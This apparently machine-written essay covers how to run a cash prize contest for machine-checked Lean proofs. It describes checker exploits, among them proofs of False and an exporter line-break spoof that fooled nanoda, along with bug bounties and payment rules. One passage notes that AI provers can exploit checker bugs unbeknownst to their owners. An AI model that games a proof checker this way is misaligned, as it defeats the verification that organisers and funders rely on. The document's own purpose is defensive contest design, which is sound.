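*blockchain theorem bounties* (Fomin, 2024) is the discussion that introduced the TheoremMarketplace site. The first version of the site's checker only ran Lean, looked at whether it reported an error, and searched for `sorry`. Kim Morrison suggested that Fomin offer a bounty for proving False so that people could start pointing out the holes. Geoffrey Irving asked whether all the bounties were already for False, since anyone who proves False can collect them all. Lean experts soon broke the checker.

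SAIR's judge comes with 79 public tests, which consist of known attacks and valid proofs that an earlier version wrongly rejected. Another four tests, which every contest should copy, give the judge malformed problems and confirm that it reports an organiser's error instead of ruling against the contestant.

Rute thought that a flaw in a system with comparator and several kernels might deserve at least $1,000. But someone who finds a bug in the trial can keep it quiet and use it later to try for the $100,000 prize. If the charity's other checks would miss a false proof one time in 20, keeping quiet is worth about $5,000 on average, so $1,000 is probably too little. If the charity paid out as soon as the judge accepted a proof, the bug would be worth nearly $100,000. Carefully reviewing proofs after the judge accepts them therefore also lowers the reward needed to get bugs reported.

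Mario Carneiro had doubts about offering money for proofs. He argued that people first think about how to cheat, so a bounty can lower the chance of getting a satisfactory answer. He recalled that a similar bounty scheme for Coq, as Rocq was then called, shut down because people broke it too often. But Niels Voss thought that occasionally losing small sums to a false proof would at least show which exploits work. Carneiro is right about the incentive, but the main prize creates it anyway, and a separate reward gives people who find bugs a reason to report them.

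The charity also needs a rule for duplicates, because one bug can appear in many different files. Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge* has a neat one. Contestants look for programs on which a formal model of the Solidity language gives a different result from the real system. The judge measures both results itself, and the organisers fix each confirmed bug before they judge the next entry. An entry that no longer works after an earlier fix is a duplicate and earns nothing. But a broad fix can remove an unrelated bug that someone has already reported but the judge has not yet tested. This hardly matters in Paradigm's contest, which awards only points on a leaderboard. If money is involved, the charity should test each report against the version that was current when the report arrived.

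### Correcting the statement during the contest

Suppose nobody notices the zero in the trial, and a contestant reports it in the third week. The charity should have a private address for such reports, because a public report could show everybody how to exploit the mistake before anyone has ruled on it. The charity should then stop accepting entries, correct the file and tell all the contestants at the same time.

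The person who wrote the statement shouldn't rule on a suspect win alone. Under the rules of the 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, jury members could raise questions and propose decisions about the track for AI models, but only a committee and the board could make binding decisions for the organisation (IOAI, 2026). A small charity could manage with three people, including at least one who had no part in writing the file.

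The corrected file adds the assumption `(hn : 0 < n)` and gets a new revision number. *Lean Eval* requires a revision number for every problem. Its server looks up the current revision instead of relying on the contestant to supply it, and the receipt for each verdict records the Lean version and the exact state of the benchmark.

How the charity should treat earlier entries depends on the mistake. The statement in the original Legendre file was false, so an entry could have passed only through a checker bug. Somebody may have had a complete proof for positive n but no way to submit it, so the charity should reopen the contest with a few days' notice. If a correction instead makes the statement harder to prove, the charity should rerun the earlier entries and give entrants, say, 30 days to repair them without losing their place in the queue.

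TheoremMarketplace had no procedure for corrections. Bolton Bailey offered a bounty for a proof that π is transcendental, but the Lean statement was that no polynomial takes the value 0 at π, which is false because the zero polynomial does. Bailey noticed within moments and posted another version, but couldn't remove the first. Rute joked that at least nobody could lose any play money on a false theorem. Bailey replied that real money would be effectively lost, because the person who put it up could never get it back.

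Damiano Testa suggested giving every statement one bounty for a proof and another, perhaps of a different size, for a disproof. In the Legendre contest, a $2,000 bounty for a disproof would have gone to the person who noticed the zero. But a large n with no prime between n² and (n + 1)² would be a famous result and deserve the full $100,000. Lean can confirm either disproof, but a person has to decide which kind the contestant has found.

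### Freezing versions or patching them

Contestants have good reason to want the software frozen, because they may spend months building on one version of Mathlib and an update can break their work just before the deadline. Organisers can still check proofs written for old versions later. SafeVerify, which checked some of the results on PutnamBench's leaderboard, has separate versions for Lean 4.9.0, 4.14.0, 4.15.0 and 4.20.0 so that people can recheck published proofs from those periods, according to Reservoir.

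But freezing the software also keeps its bugs in place. When Trail of Bits announced the string fault in September 2026, the fix was available only in a release candidate, a test version of the next release. A contest that allowed native evaluation and had promised to use only stable versions would have had no safe version to move to.

Patching can also hurt honest contestants. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026) describes a kernel that rejects certain recursive type definitions which earlier kernels could accept. An honest entry that used one would have passed before the update and would fail after it. An update can also change what the official theorem means if a definition in Mathlib has changed. *Lean Eval* currently supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. Its automatic tests check that the statements compile in both, but not that they mean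 the same thing.

The charity can freeze the Lean and Mathlib versions that contestants write for and keep updating the checkers that read the exported proof. This only works if new checkers can still read the old export format, so the charity should test each new checker release on a few saved sample exports. If a new checker rejects an entry because of a bug fix, the contestant gets the same 30 days to repair the entry.

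Someone also has to follow Lean's release notes. CVE-2026-72844, the public vulnerability notice for the kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof, came out on 20 August, 23 days after the fix. An organiser who waited for the notice could have paid a false winner before it appeared.

### From a pass to a payment

In the fifth month, comparator accepts a 60,000-line proof from a company's AI prover. A day later, a university team submits another proof and claims to have finished first.

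The simplest rule is that the earliest entry to pass wins, judged by when it was submitted rather than when it was checked. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that researchers already use Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before writing a version that people can follow. On a public blockchain, where others can see an entry before it is final, somebody could copy the proof and have their own version recorded first. Adam Kurkiewicz proposed that contestants first publish only a hash of their proof and reveal the proof later, with the win going to the earliest matching hash. An ordinary contest with a private upload page doesn't need this, but it is an easy way to protect contestants who don't trust the organiser.

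The charity then rebuilds the entry from an archived copy on a clean machine and runs the newest checkers on the export. It should also have each checker print the theorem it checked. James Hanson showed why in Fomin's discussion in January 2026. Lean's exporter wrote one entry per line at the time, and Hanson gave a definition a name that contained a line break followed by text that looked like another entry. When nanoda read the file, the fake entry replaced Fermat's Last Theorem with the fact that every natural number is at least 0, and nanoda reported success. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, correctly objected that it had checked a valid proof and would have displayed the statement it actually checked if set to do so. But a judge that ran nanoda alone and read only its final message would have accepted the file as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The trick shouldn't work on Comparator,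 which compares the exported statements with the official ones.

A waiting period comes next. It is useful only if outsiders can see the proof, so the charity should publish the proof straight away. *Lean Eval* lets contestants keep their source private or have it released two months after acceptance. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but in a prize contest it would prevent outsiders from looking for mistakes before the prize is paid.

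For $100,000, a 30-day wait seems better for the charity than the week or so Bolton Bailey suggested for TheoremMarketplace, because several kernel fixes can arrive in 30 days, as they did in the summer of 2026. Two days is clearly too short for this much money. The bet in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is about whether a flawed proof can survive 48 hours of expert attention, and according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian, somebody took three days to reduce the false Collatz disproof to a bug report, even though the disproof's author was hardly trying to hide the trick.

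During the wait, an expert who didn't write the challenge file rereads the statement and checks the literature. The registry in *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026) divides the work similarly, with automatic checks on the proofs and human experts who sign off on the statements. The literature check matters because a valid proof may be of a known result. When Paul Lezeau told Hatfield that the "open" problem solved by Gemini 3 Flash was a trivial known bound, Hatfield agreed within a day to withdraw the claim and drop the problem, which was easy because no money had changed hands.

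Experts sometimes have to rule on a forbidden shortcut too. In July 2025, Harmonic's solutions to the International Mathematical Olympiad used `native_decide`. Morrison checked each use by hand and concluded that they were fine, if a bit scary. This was a sensible way to assess a company's announcement, but a contest shouldn't make such exceptions afterwards, because other contestants may have spent weeks avoiding the same shortcut.

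Finally, the charity publishes everything that someone else needs to repeat the check. For the Erdős disproof, this is one readable file and one script that downloads the right tools and runs comparator. Its entry in Palomar can't be changed, and any improvement needs a new version. The charity should add the exported proof, the checker versions and their reports. According to Palomar, a successful check does not establish that a result is new or important, or that it matches its source. The expert's signed reading of the statement is therefore also evidence and should be in the same archive.

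### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Suppose the charity had made a different mistake and typed an arrow, Lean's symbol for "if … then", where it meant "and":

```
theorem legendre (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime → n ^ 2 < p ∧ p < (n + 1) ^ 2 :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
```

The last line is a complete proof. It sets p = 0, and the claim "if 0 is prime, then 0 lies between n² and (n + 1)²" is true because 0 isn't prime. Every checker would correctly accept this proof. Does the contestant get $100,000?

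The contestant can argue that the charity published a theorem and promised money for a proof of it. If organisers can refuse to pay because they meant something else, contestants have to trust their good faith, which a machine-checked contest is supposed to make unnecessary. Having to pay would also give organisers a strong reason to check their files. But the charity would lose its whole budget to a typing error and learn nothing about primes. The next contest would attract people who search for typing errors, and AI systems are very good at that. Rute called such a loss a costly user error, and it is one reason he doubted that theorem bounties would work in practice.

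Organisers can rule fairly on a suspect win by comparing the Lean theorem with the plain-English statement, provided that the rules establish this test from the start. If the two don't match, the contestant gets a fixed reward for exposing the fault, perhaps $5,000, and the main prize stays open. If they do match, the charity pays in full, even if the problem turns out to be very easy. Under this rule, an organiser who had copied Erdős Problem 124 faithfully from the 1997 text would have had to pay for the easy version, which seems right because the organiser chose the text.

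### Automatic payment or a human ruling

Fomin wanted TheoremMarketplace to pay automatically so that nobody could cheat a contestant out of a reward. This is an advantage because a jury can be slow, biased or reluctant to pay. But automatic payment also lets the first person to find a bug in the judge or a mistake in a statement exploit it for money. Bolton Bailey proposed the week-long wait as a compromise. If anybody found a proof of False during that week, several trusted people could take joint control of the funds.

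Existing contests have settled on very different arrangements:

| Contest | What decides the result | A rule worth noticing |
|---|---|---|
| First AIMO Progress Prize, 2024 | Scores on a private leaderboard | Winners must publish their code, methods, data and model parameters |
| Lean's leaderboard | comparator with two kernels | Each receipt records the versions used |
| PutnamBench leaderboard | Varies; SafeVerify checked some entries | Old proofs need a checker for their version of Lean |
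| TheoremMarketplace | SafeVerify, then automatic payment in play money | Nobody can withdraw a faulty bounty |
| SAIR challenge, stage two | The organiser's own Lean judge | Organisers' errors don't count against contestants |
| SAT Competition, main track | Verified certificate checkers | One wrong certificate disqualifies a solver |

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) shows that having a suitable tool doesn't settle a contest's rules. Lean's developers built comparator to support AIMO's contests on Kaggle, but those contests have so far relied mostly on other methods. AIMO Prize set aside $253,952 of the first contest's $1.048 million for the top five teams on the private leaderboard. The rest would go to the first team to score at least 47 out of 50 on both the public and private leaderboards, or roll over if no team did. In *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, a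 discussion of the third contest opened by Deleted User 968128 (2025), AIMO adviser Kevin Buzzard pointed out that the contest had nothing to do with Lean. Experts graded the proofs in a June 2026 contest with six olympiad-style problems, according to AIMO Prize's *Big news! We launched a new competition* (2026).

Lean's leaderboard counts a problem as solved exactly when comparator accepts the solution. This works well for ordinary theorems, but some of the leaderboard's problems also contain definition holes, and Lean's developers warn that comparator alone can't check those. The leaderboard's maintainers can correct a mistake later, but contest organizers who paid prizes under the same rule might never recover the money.

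Solver competitions have good reason to punish wrong answers harshly, since the organisers can't always detect them. A rejected Lean proof harms nobody and uses only checking time, so the charity should limit the number of attempts instead of punishing failures. *Lean Eval* allows each contestant four active submissions at once.

An AI prover can exploit a bug without its owner knowing, as the training runs in the previous section showed. The charity should therefore void any entry that depends on a bug, whatever the contestant intended, but disqualify the contestant only if there is evidence that they knew and kept quiet. Contestants who report an exploit in their own entry should get the bug reward.

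For the main prize, a human ruling is better than automatic payment, but the panel shouldn't have unlimited discretion. The charity can list the grounds for refusal in advance and require payment if none of them applies by the end of the waiting period. Contestants then have nearly the same security as with automatic payment, and the charity has time to catch a false proof.

### Terms for a government-funded challenge

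A government agency could use the same rules, but it has to justify its spending in public and may find it hard to change the terms later. The duties should therefore be in the terms themselves, not in a technical guide that the contest's staff can edit. They could read like this:

1. The agency publishes the formal statement, its plain-English meaning, all software versions, the file hashes, the permitted axioms and the names of the checkers at least 60 days before opening. During this period it pays for successful attacks on the judge.
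2. Only a named panel may amend a statement. It gives written reasons, numbers each revision and allows 30 days for repairs to earlier entries.
3. Contestants write for fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib. The agency may update the checkers at any time and rechecks every winning entry before payment.
4. Payment falls due 30 days after the agency publishes a winning entry, unless the panel finds that a current checker rejects it, that the formal statement differs from its published meaning, or that the entry breaks a published rule.
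5. A contestant may appeal to reviewers who had no part in writing the statement or building the judge.
6. The agency keeps everything needed to repeat the check in a public archive for at least ten years.

The agency also has to decide what winners must publish. AIMO's requirement to release the code, data and model parameters makes sense when the aim is to improve open AI models. If the agency only wants a theorem proved, it should require only the proof. Nobody needs the model to check the proof, and a company may not enter if it has to release its model.

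The budget should include money for the people who maintain the checkers. The two specialists behind the 48-hour bet ask funders to support Lean's kernel developers and the volunteers building a verified kernel, so that such projects have enough staff to handle bug reports as they arrive. An agency that pays strangers to find bugs in Lean will send those reports to the same small group, and it can't safely pay a winner until somebody has fixed the bugs.
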